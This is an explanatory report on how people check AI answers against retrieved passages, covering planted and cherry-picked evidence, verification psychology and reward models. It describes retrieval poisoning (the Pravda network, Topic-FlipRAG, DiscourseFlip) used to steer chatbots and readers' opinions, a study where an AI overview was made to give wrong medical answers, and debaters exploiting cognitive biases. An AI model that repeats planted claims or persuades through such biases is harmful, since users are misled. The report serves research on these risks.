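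In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people to answer one of three medical questions and let them search freely. Pogacar and colleagues had used two of these questions, both about ineffective treatments. One group saw ordinary results. Another saw an AI overview above the ordinary results, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the medical question directly. A third group had the same overview and a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources without giving the answer, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy.

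Google's AI Overviews also contain errors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored them on medical questions against physicians' criteria. About 22 per cent of the overviews that the researchers could check for inaccurate or harmful content contained some, with rates ranging from 13.0 to 35.4 per cent by type of question. The questions averaged almost 44 words, so the rate for ordinary short searches may differ.

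A summary can also reduce the variety of evidence that people see. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), an analysis of 2.8 million search results, found that AI search gave less varied answers than traditional search and linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. The paper also cites research in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent when it did not.

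### Misleading and irrelevant passages compared

Pogacar and colleagues argue that search engineers should distinguish irrelevant pages from incorrect ones. Standard measures of search quality give both a value of zero, as if each only wasted the reader's time. They propose giving incorrect pages a negative value, because an incorrect page can undo the benefit of correct ones. Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests that an on-topic but useless passage should sometimes have a negative value too.

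Useless passages and mostly wrong search results led to different mistakes. In Goyal and colleagues' study, adding a useless second passage lowered accuracy by 8 points, almost entirely because people rejected more correct answers. In Pogacar and colleagues' study, mostly wrong results lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with no results, and the share of verdicts that were the opposite of the truth rose from 20 to 38 per cent. People may keep looking after wrongly rejecting a correct answer, but they have little reason to once they have found apparent proof of a false one.

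The two studies differ too much to conclude from these figures that a misleading passage is two and a half times as harmful as an irrelevant one. Goyal and colleagues added one passage to another that already contained the correct answer, while Pogacar and colleagues showed eight wrong pages and two correct ones. Goyal and colleagues' participants had to agree or disagree with an AI's answer, while Pogacar and colleagues' students had no suggested answer and could choose "inconclusive", which always counted as an error. The 8-point drop could also be due to chance. A fair comparison would need the same people to check similar claims with one passage of each kind.

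The total harm also depends on how common each kind of passage is. In the searches that Hagström and colleagues labelled, insufficient or irrelevant passages were far more common than passages from sites listed as questionable, conspiracist or satirical. On well-documented subjects, insufficient or irrelevant passages could therefore cause more mistakes overall, even if each one does less harm. In a data void, where unreliable pages rank high and often repeat one another, misleading passages probably do more harm overall.

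## Passages chosen or planted to persuade the verifier

Search systems often return poor passages by accident, but people also choose or plant passages to influence a verdict. They can select true passages that favour a wrong answer, or place false pages where a search system will find them. Selection is hard to detect by checking the passages, because every sentence in them may be accurate.

### True sentences selected for a wrong answer

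In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues built software that picked the sentence in a text most likely to convince a reader of a given answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The texts came from RACE and DREAM, two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has articles and stories with four answer options per question, and DREAM has dialogues with three.

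In one DREAM dialogue, two people discuss what might change in the next 50 years. A question asks what they are talking about, and the correct answer is "possible changes in the future", not "computers in the future" or "people's imagination". One speaker predicts that a computer will work like the human brain, and later says, "That's only my personal imagination!" Either line, quoted alone, could lead someone who hasn't read the dialogue to choose a wrong answer.

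The researchers tested 100 questions from each set. For each sentence from the text, five people saw the question, the options and that sentence alone, then answered. The table gives results for the software version that was most persuasive for wrong answers in each set.

| Exam | Answer that the sentence was meant to support | Chose that answer without a sentence | Chose it with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
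| RACE | The correct answer | 52.5% | 74.6% |
| RACE | One of the wrong answers | 15.8% | 31.1% |
| DREAM | The correct answer | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| DREAM | One of the wrong answers | 28.4% | 38.7% |

On RACE, one sentence chosen to support a particular wrong answer almost doubled the share of people who picked that answer. It multiplied the odds of their picking it by about 2.4, while a sentence chosen to support the correct answer multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.7. The difference was much larger on DREAM, where the figures were about 1.6 for wrong answers and 5 for correct ones.

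Sentences picked by hand misled readers only slightly less often than those the software picked. When three people chose the strongest sentences, readers gave the targeted wrong answer 30.4 per cent of the time on RACE and 33.5 per cent on DREAM.

### Why genuine quotations can mislead

Suppose researchers have run 20 studies of a treatment. Each study has a 70 per cent chance of finding a benefit if the treatment works, and a 20 per cent chance of finding one by accident if it doesn't. An undecided verifier sees accurate quotations from three studies, all of which found a benefit.

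If someone picked the three studies at random, the likelihood ratio is (0.70/0.20)³, or about 43, and belief that the treatment works should rise from 50 to 98 per cent.

But suppose the seller of the treatment read all 20 studies and quoted three that found a benefit. The seller could do this whenever at least three such studies existed, which is almost certain if the treatment works and 79 per cent likely if it does nothing. The ratio is then 1.00/0.79, or about 1.3, so belief should rise only to 56 per cent. If the verifier then learns that the other 17 found no benefit, belief should fall almost to zero.

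The three quotations are the same in each case. To judge how strong they are as evidence, the verifier has to ask who chose them, how many passages that person chose from, and what the rest contained.

### When both sides choose the passages

Passages selected by one side are less likely to mislead a verifier who also sees the other side's selection. In the example, an opponent of the treatment could answer the seller's three studies with 17 others. Perez and colleagues tested something similar by showing people the sentences the software selected for all the answer options together. On RACE, people saw about three sentences from an 18-sentence text.

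With the best version of the software, people answered 73.2 per cent of RACE questions correctly, against 52.5 per cent with no text and 82.3 per cent with the full text. But competing selections were no better than a neutral one, since readers were 73.5 per cent accurate when people picked out important sentences without favouring any answer. With some other versions of the software, accuracy was as low as 65.7 per cent.

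For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, each citing one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because it was harder to defend.

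One question is about what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si Pond. The correct answer is that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would see him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted a genuine line about Pond wanting a more tangible reward than a watch, but that doesn't suggest humility.

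The researchers then gave 194 people 90 seconds to answer each question. Everyone could scroll through the story. Depending on the condition, they saw it alone, with both writers' excerpts, or with both writers' excerpts and arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story.

| What readers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5 to 70.2% |
| Story and excerpts | 72.3 to 74.0% |
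| Story, excerpts and arguments | 67.7 to 71.7% |

The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Guessing would have given 50 per cent accuracy. The excerpts raised accuracy in all three groups, even though writers had chosen about half of them to support wrong answers. Adding the arguments did not raise it further.

Readers were also more likely to choose an answer that had more excerpts. Each extra excerpt raised an answer's share of the choices by 2.8 percentage points when readers saw excerpts alone, and by 4.2 points when they saw the arguments too. Preferring such answers can be sensible if better answers are easier to support with excerpts, but an advocate can also add excerpts to make a weak case look strong.

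Of the 91 people who completed a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Distrusting the arguments did not make people more accurate. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the two arguments may not have helped because neither pointed out the other's flaws.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a second experiment, in which the same researchers tested this idea. Writers added a rebuttal to each argument, and 16 of the best-performing readers from a pilot had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. With the story and excerpts alone, readers were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference was not significant.

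Persuasive techniques can also give one side an advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about stories, and one debater sometimes used an argument designed around a cognitive bias. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62 per cent). The expected figure would be 50 per cent if the debaters were otherwise evenly matched and the technique had no effect.

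### How often AI search uses planted pages

The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian material. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard found that the network republishes content from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produces none of its own. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

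The size of the network's output fits that suspicion. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that the German edition alone had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. But when NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, the chatbots named the network as a source only twice.

Larger audits disagree about how often such material gets into AI answers. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that this reflected successful manipulation. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 per cent of responses repeated disinformation, according to a summary by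 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

Two audits from 2026 found higher rates. Demos, a British think tank, tested models from five companies on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The founder of the Wagner mercenary force created the foundation, which presents itself as a human rights group and is under EU and US sanctions. Lasi.lv's Latvian report *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* gives the main results. The other audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

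| Audit | Subject of the questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin-linked narratives | 5% repeated disinformation, 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites |
| Demos | Narratives from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% used its material in a way that could spread propaganda, 52% rejected or rebutted the claims |
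| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated contested or false claims |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI looked for data voids and also counted contested claims, some of which may not be false. The models differed too, and OpenAI said in response to Demos that the model tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public version of ChatGPT. None of these percentages estimates how often people come across planted material in ordinary use.

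Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots refer to such sites because of gaps in the available information, not because of manipulation. Both explanations can be partly true, since a planted page has the best chance of ranking high in a data void. They suggest different remedies, however, because publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would help with a gap whether or not anyone had tried to exploit it.

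### One page that misleads both the model and the verifier

In one of Demos's tests, a Mistral model cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice for a claim about cryptocurrency mining projects supposedly run by Ukraine's president. A reader who followed the citation would find a page that supports the answer, published by what looks like a human rights organisation. The citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim, because the model took the claim from that page.

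Opening a citation is a good way to catch a claim that misreports its source, but a poor way to catch one that accurately reports a false page. Suppose cited pages support 90 per cent of the true claims a model takes from the web and 90 per cent of the false claims it takes from planted pages. For a verifier trying to tell these two kinds of claim apart, support on the cited page has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.90, or 1, so finding it should not change the verifier's belief.

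A new search may not help either. A query that copies the answer's wording can return the planted page again, just as copied headlines often led participants in Aslett and colleagues' study to unreliable sites. The model and the verifier would then agree only because both relied on the same source.

In other cases, the reader has no source to check. Demos found that 30.9 per cent of answers discussed the organisation's narratives without attributing the information to a sanctioned source. When chatbots do provide links, some people follow them. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports web analytics showing that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin media sites between October and December 2025. The figures do not show whether those visitors were checking an answer, or whether they believed what they read.

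A model's existing knowledge protects it somewhat, but not reliably, against misleading passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested systems that write answers from retrieved passages. Accuracy began to fall even when only a small part of the retrieved text was misleading, and models often abandoned answers they had previously got right. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that planted documents often have little effect if the search system misses them or ranks them low, and that modern models sometimes resist them.

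### Experiments that measured people

Most studies of planted documents measure only how the documents affect the model's answers. Two studies also measured the opinions of people who read those answers, but neither tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

In *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), 54 students asked a question-answering system about controversial topics, in three rounds per topic, and then rated their own position from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). For some students, the researchers had manipulated the system's sources. Average support for colonising space was 0.76 among students who used the unmanipulated system and 0.59 among those whose system drew on sources slanted against the idea.

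*DiscourseFlip* (2026) tested 81 students and also checked whether they noticed the manipulation. Opinions of Joe Biden and LeBron James stayed largely stable in a group that used a clean system. In a second group, which used a manipulated system, 52 per cent moved towards the position the researchers had chosen. If the students were split equally into three groups, that is 14 of 27 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70 per cent.

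The third group used the manipulated system too, but their task was to judge whether its answers showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

| What the third group concluded | Answers slanted about Biden | Answers slanted about James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, with the right target | 22% | 7% |
| Manipulated, with the wrong target | 52% | 41% |
| Normal | 26% | 52% |

Many of these students suspected something, but few could say what the manipulation was about. Their suspicion is hard to interpret because no group checked unmanipulated answers for comparison, and students who had just been asked to look for bias might have reported it in those too. Ordinary readers, who get no such prompt, would probably notice less.

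Participants in both experiments read answers that a model had written from the altered sources. The results therefore show how planted material can reach people through a model, but not how well a verifier would judge the planted pages after reading them directly.

### Copies that look like confirmation

A verifier who doubts a page will often look for others that agree with it. Automatic copies of the page add no evidence, as with the copied news stories in data voids, and the more copies there are, the more misleading the apparent agreement becomes. Four independent pages, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, should raise belief from 50 to 99 per cent, but one such page and three copies of it should raise belief only to 75 per cent.

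Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people make this adjustment. They showed 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite. Another group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

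Compared with the group that read one article on each side, agreement was 15 points higher among people who read about four experts and 13 points higher among people who read about one expert four times. Participants had noticed the repetition, since they were good at picking the cited experts from a list afterwards.

Their behaviour could be reasonable, since an economist whom four journalists all chose to quote may be particularly well qualified. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with essays about a tax policy, written by students who had no expertise to judge their sources. Four independent sources raised agreement by 12 points, and one repeated source raised it by 11. In a third experiment, people had to identify the sources before giving their rating, and the increases were 14 and 11 points.

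Across the three experiments, the average effect of independent sources was only about 2 points larger than that of a single repeated source. Given the standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be between −1 and 5 points, so people discounted repetition only slightly, if at all.

With more repetition, people seem to distinguish better between one repeated source and several independent ones. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. For the first few posts, citing several experts rather than one made little difference. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same expert again. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had a similar result. The paper also cites earlier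 work in which only 23 per cent of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources.

These experiments made the repetition easy to see. The articles about Japan showed the expert's name in blue and underlined, like a link, and Connor Desai and colleagues excluded people who misremembered who had been cited. Planted copies are harder to recognise. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the Pravda network as republishing its material through "seemingly independent websites". NDR found that 80 per cent of the German edition's sources were channels on Telegram, a messaging app, some belonging to Russian state media and others with names such as "Lame Duck". Two articles on different sites can therefore name different sources but repeat the same original post, and a verifier would have to trace both back to that post to find out.

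## Why people misjudge weak evidence

Useless material can make people either doubt an answer or trust it more. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, a passage that did not answer the question lowered agreement with correct answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations raised trust even though people rarely opened them. A general tendency to believe whatever looks researched would explain the higher trust but not the lower agreement.

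Psychologists have several explanations for how people handle weak evidence. Most come from experiments with photographs, personality descriptions, political forecasts or games, so applying them to retrieved passages is usually an inference.

### Claims that are easier to picture

"Truthiness" is the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut and not from books. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) tested whether a photo that proves nothing can make a claim feel true. They showed 92 students in New Zealand 80 celebrity names, half of them with a photo of the person at work. Some students judged the claim that each person was alive, and others judged the claim that each person was dead. For unfamiliar names, the photos made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim. A repeat with 48 Canadian students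 had a similar result.

In a further experiment with 54 students, words had the same effect as photos. Instead of the picture, some students saw a short description, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". Of the materials used in the four experiments, these descriptions are the most like a retrieved passage. The last experiment, with 70 students, used trivia. For example, the claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches came with a photo of macadamia nuts. The photos mainly affected judgments of difficult claims.

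The usual explanation is that related material makes a claim easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. They may also see support for the claim in material that doesn't support it. In a pilot for a later study, one person accepted a claim linking macadamia nuts to peaches because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

If passages work like photos, an on-topic passage that neither supports nor refutes a claim should make people more willing to accept the claim, whether it is true or false. The criterion (c) would fall and discrimination (d') would stay the same. Newman, Garry and colleagues found this pattern with photos in several of the eight experiments in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*. Related photos lowered c by about 0.16 and had no consistent effect on d'. With a shift of that size, someone who would otherwise accept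 half of a set of difficult claims would accept about 56 per cent.

The effect depended on what else people saw. Unrelated photos, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, made no difference when they appeared among related ones, but lowered belief when all of a person's photos were unrelated. In two experiments with 301 people each, one group saw a related photo with every claim, another saw an unrelated photo with every claim, and a third saw no photos. The groups did not differ significantly in either experiment. A claim seems to feel true when it is easier to process than the claims around it.

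This makes truthiness a poor explanation for Ding and colleagues' result. They also compared separate groups, yet the groups shown citations trusted the answers more. An unopened citation also doesn't help anyone picture the claim.

Attempts to replicate truthiness have had mixed results. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments in which the effect was usually small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. In one of the six, with 275 students, it was not significant. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that the effect lasted 48 hours, but *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words* (Pulm, Gast and Rummel, 2024) found no effect either immediately or after 48 hours. Photos also did not increase "true" answers in a false-memory experiment by Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, reported in *Photographs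 and the Misinformation Effect*. The related finding that brain images make scientific arguments more convincing mostly disappeared in a large replication, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*.

King-Nyberg's experiments suggest that seeing a claim more than once has a stronger influence. In one experiment, people who had seen the claims in an earlier phase judged 73 per cent of them true, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw them only once. When the earlier phase showed photos without the claims, the figures were 56 and 54 per cent, so the repeated claims probably caused the increase. If the same applies to searching, several passages that repeat a claim's wording could raise belief more than a passage that is only about the same subject.

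### Useless details that weaken useful ones

The psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect in 1981. Participants predicted a person's behaviour based on a group the person belonged to. Extra details that had no bearing on the behaviour "watered down" the group's influence, as Peters and Rothbart put it in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*.

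A reader who averages passages instead of combining their likelihood ratios will underuse the useful ones. Suppose a useful passage has a ratio of 4, which should raise belief in a claim from 50 to 80 per cent. Ratios multiply, so adding a useless passage, with a ratio of 1, should leave belief at 80 per cent. A reader who averages would instead combine that 80 per cent with the 50 per cent that the useless passage supports alone, and end up at 65. The same happens with evidence against a false claim. A passage with a ratio of 1/4 should lower belief from 50 to 20 per cent, but averaging it with a useless passage would lower belief only to 35.

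Dilution should therefore make people agree with correct and wrong answers at more similar rates. Goyal and colleagues' experiment resembles a dilution experiment, because the useless passage appeared beside one that contained the correct answer. People agreed with correct answers more often than wrong ones by 28 percentage points without the useless passage and by 14 points with it. However, almost all of the change came from lower agreement with correct answers. If people had simply averaged the evidence, they would also have agreed more often with any wrong answers that the main passage gave them reason to doubt.

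Peters and Rothbart offer a different explanation that may fit better. They conclude from two experiments that useless details matter because they change how typical a person seems of the group. Details that make the person seem less typical weaken the prediction about them, and details that make the person seem more typical can strengthen it. By analogy, Goyal and colleagues' useless passages about a rival candidate may have weakened correct answers, and those about the AI's choice may have strengthened wrong ones, but nobody has tested this.

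When a useless detail weakens a belief, the final belief may be too weak, or the earlier one may have been too strong. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. Participants judged likelihood ratios for simple visual evidence, so the researchers could compare each judgement with the correct value. As the title indicates, they attribute the effect to how people draw inferences from the evidence, not to dilution.

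Consumer research offers a closer parallel to fact-checking. Meyvis (2002) considers people who look for evidence that a product has a particular benefit and find information they can see is irrelevant. The dilution effect implies that this information may weaken their belief in the benefit. If so, a passage may influence fact-checkers' verdicts even when they recognise that it is useless.

### Evidence that fits more than one answer

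Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt and two co-workers argued in 1979 that people often consider how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true but neglect how likely it would be if the claim were false. They called this error pseudodiagnosticity. In a common version of their task, participants learn how often a finding occurs if one hypothesis is true, and can then look up one more figure. Most choose a figure for a different finding, although the useful choice is how often the original finding occurs if the hypothesis is false.

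Suppose an AI answer says that a herbal tea cures colds, and a retrieved passage reports that most people who drank it recovered within a week. Such a report might turn up 90 per cent of the time if the tea works. But most colds get better anyway, so the same report might turn up 75 per cent of the time if the tea does nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, so a reader who was 50 per cent sure that the tea works should now be only about 55 per cent sure. A reader who considers only the 90 per cent will be much too confident.

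A second passage doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it reports that the drinkers slept better, which is also 90 per cent likely if the tea works. If the tea works and the two reports are independent, the chance of finding both is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. The reader still doesn't know how likely both reports would be if the tea did nothing. If both were certain to appear even then, the combined ratio would be 0.81 and belief should fall from 50 to 45 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance of appearing, the ratio would be 81 and belief should rise to 99 per cent.

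Pseudodiagnosticity would lead verifiers to accept a claim when a passage matches it, even if the passage matches other answers equally well. It may also affect what they search for. Some of Aslett and colleagues' participants copied a headline into Google, which is a way of looking for pages that fit the story rather than for what would be online if it were false. The experiment did not record why people chose their queries, so this is only a possible explanation.

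Kern and Doherty (1982) studied the error in medical diagnosis and attributed it to the difficulty of weighing symptoms and diagnoses at the same time. How a task is set up also matters. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) reports five experiments, with 567 students, on when people look for the right data. One of its two main conclusions concerns tasks that are already highly structured. Search engine users get little of that structure because they have to think of the alternative themselves.

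### Weak arguments that backfire

A weak argument for a claim should raise belief slightly or not at all. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported in 2011 that it can lower belief instead, which they called the weak evidence effect. For example, in October 2010 they asked people to estimate how likely the Republicans were to win the US House of Representatives, and told some of them that the *Denver Post* had endorsed a Republican candidate in Colorado (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

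The Phoenix's *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* reports that the researchers also let people choose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House. The bet was worth more on average to anyone who thought the Republicans had more than a one in three chance. People who had read about the endorsement were less likely to take the bet, so the effect was not limited to loosely worded estimates of probability. ABC News (2011) reports that the study included five experiments. In another example, people who read a weak reason to expect stability in Afghanistan thought stability less likely than people who read no reason.

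Fernbach and colleagues attribute the effect to people concentrating on the reason in front of them and failing to think of others. Another possible explanation is that people have a minimum standard for an argument and count anything below it as evidence against the claim. A reader quoted in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that people are content with an intuition until a weak argument makes them look for a better one.

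Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, propose that it can be reasonable to doubt a claim more after seeing weak evidence for it. If someone who wants to persuade you offers only a weak argument, they probably have nothing stronger. They tested this with a game in which 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each revealed one. One earned a reward if the judge decided "longer" and the other if the judge decided "shorter".

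Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick, and every length is equally likely. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four sticks should average 5 inches. All five should then average 5.2 inches, with about a 58 per cent chance that their average exceeds 5. But if the contestant always reveals the longest stick, the other four must be shorter than 6 inches and should average 3.5. All five should then average 4 inches, and the chance that their average exceeds 5 falls to about 4 per cent.

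Before judging, participants predicted which stick each contestant would choose from an example set. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, these people's average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. The average among the other participants was 50.1. The backfire effect therefore appeared only among people who had reason to infer from a weak stick that the contestant had nothing stronger, and even they lowered their belief less than they should have if they were certain of the contestant's strategy.

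The researchers did not randomly assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. The statistical model based on expectations also fitted the data only slightly better than the best model without them.

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn has studied being "damned by faint praise". A reference that mentions only an applicant's punctuality and politeness suggests there was nothing better to mention. Barnett and colleagues note that this inference makes sense only if the writer knew the applicant well enough to mention something better.

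Likewise, a poor passage from a search counts against a claim only to the extent that the search would have found a better one if the claim were true. This could be why Irons and colleagues' participants accepted fewer answers with three paragraphs than with the full article. But no participants judged the answers without evidence, so the result doesn't show that the paragraphs lowered belief.

### Presuming that everything shown is relevant

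In conversation, people normally say only what is relevant, so listeners assume that whatever they hear is relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this assumption partly explains dilution, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information. Its experiment found this effect when people judged a product from positive or negative information with useless information added. On this account, people tried to use the added information because they presumed that someone had included it for a reason.

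The same presumption could explain truthiness, since people might treat a photo as tentative evidence. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, tested this against the explanation based on ease of processing, using claims such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". If people presume that any related photo is evidence, a picture of either product should raise belief. If belief depends on ease of processing, a picture of the first product should raise it and a picture of the second should lower it, because people think about the first product and then compare it with the second.

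The researchers ran two experiments with 1,200 people in total.

| Products in the claim | Photo | Judged true with the photo | Judged true without a photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to picture | First product | 61.5% and 58.0% | 52.6% and 51.0% |
| Hard to picture | Second product | 49.7% and 52.1% | 52.6% and 51.0% |
| Easy to picture | First product | 54.0% and 53.8% | 53.6% and 52.3% |
| Easy to picture | Second product | 45.8% and 47.0% | 53.6% and 52.3% |

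Each cell gives the results of the two experiments in order. Photos of the first product raised belief when the products were hard to picture, and photos of the second product lowered belief when the products were easy to picture. The other differences were not significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results support ease of processing as the explanation and do not support the idea that people treat photos as evidence.

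This conclusion may not apply to citations. People have more reason to presume that a citation is relevant, because its purpose is to support a sentence, whereas a photo of shrimp obviously can't show what will happen to prices. Experiments may also strengthen this presumption, because participants tend to see researchers as cooperative and may assume that the researchers chose each passage for a reason. Jain and colleagues may have weakened the presumption by warning raters that the evidence might be irrelevant.

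### The effort of opening a source

A reader who presumes that a source supports a sentence has little reason to spend time opening it. The reader can then trust the sentence because it has a citation, without knowing what the source says. This would explain why citations raised trust although participants rarely even looked at the web addresses.

It can be sensible not to open a cited source. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of an AI system's claims are true, and the cited pages support 80 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones. A reader who accepts every claim without checking is right 70 per cent of the time. A reader who opens every page and accepts only the supported claims is right 74 per cent of the time, correctly accepting 56 per cent of all claims (0.70 × 0.80) and correctly rejecting 18 per cent (0.30 × 0.60). Checking 100 pages therefore produces four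 more correct verdicts. At one minute per page, each extra correct verdict takes 25 minutes, which may be worthwhile for a medical decision but not for a quiz question.

No experiment appears to have measured how the effort of checking sources affects whether verifiers open them. The closest evidence is King-Nyberg's analysis of response times, which gives some support to the idea that photos influence fast decisions more than slow ones. Effort can't be the only problem, since participants in Goyal and colleagues' study had both passages on the screen and highlights did not help them.

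### When belief rises and when it falls

The explanations make different predictions because they apply to different situations.

| Situation | Likely effect of useless material | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The source stays closed | More acceptance | Presumed relevance and effort |
| The reader glances at it and knows little about the subject | Slightly more acceptance | Truthiness |
| The reader combines it with useful evidence | Less influence for the useful evidence | Dilution |
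| The reader compares it only with the proposed answer | More acceptance if it fits | Pseudodiagnosticity |
| The reader expects to see the best evidence available | Less acceptance | Weak evidence effect |

The most important difference between Ding and colleagues' results and Goyal and colleagues' is probably whether the reader opens the source. Readers who presume that a source is relevant may trust an answer more before opening the source, and less after opening it and finding nothing useful. Sohn and colleagues' pilot fits this pattern, since participants seldom adopted an answer after opening an unrelated source, but it had only six participants.

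Prior knowledge should reduce truthiness, because the photos mainly affected judgments about unfamiliar names, difficult trivia and products that were hard to picture. It could also strengthen the weak evidence effect, since people who know a subject well have a better idea of what good evidence looks like. The second prediction has not been tested with retrieved passages.

A proposed answer encourages pseudodiagnosticity by giving the reader something to match against a passage. The reader can also treat the passages as the AI's evidence for its answer, and doubt the answer if that evidence is weak. Without a proposed answer, a useless passage has no verdict to support or undermine, so it should leave more people undecided. Goyal and colleagues always showed an answer and Pogacar and colleagues never did, but their materials differed too much for a comparison. Testing this prediction would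 require giving the same useless passages to people with and without a proposed answer, and letting both groups reply "cannot tell".

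## What verification errors do to AI training and evaluation

When a developer trains an AI model on verifiers' verdicts, the damage from one verifier's mistake depends on whether other verifiers make the same mistake and on what the developer rewards.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe an early system of this kind at OpenAI. They gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser, with which it searched Bing, quoted extracts from pages and then wrote an answer that cited them. Human verdicts shaped its answers in three steps:

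1. Contractors compared two answers to the same question, each with its own quotations, and decided which was better or whether they were equally good. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons.
2. The researchers used about 16,000 of these to train a reward model, a second model that reads an answer with its quotations and gives it a score. It learned to give higher scores to the answers that contractors preferred.
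3. The researchers used the scores to improve the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A simpler method was to generate up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score.

The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

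Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a one-point lead predicts that 73 per cent will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, counting a tie as half a win for each answer.

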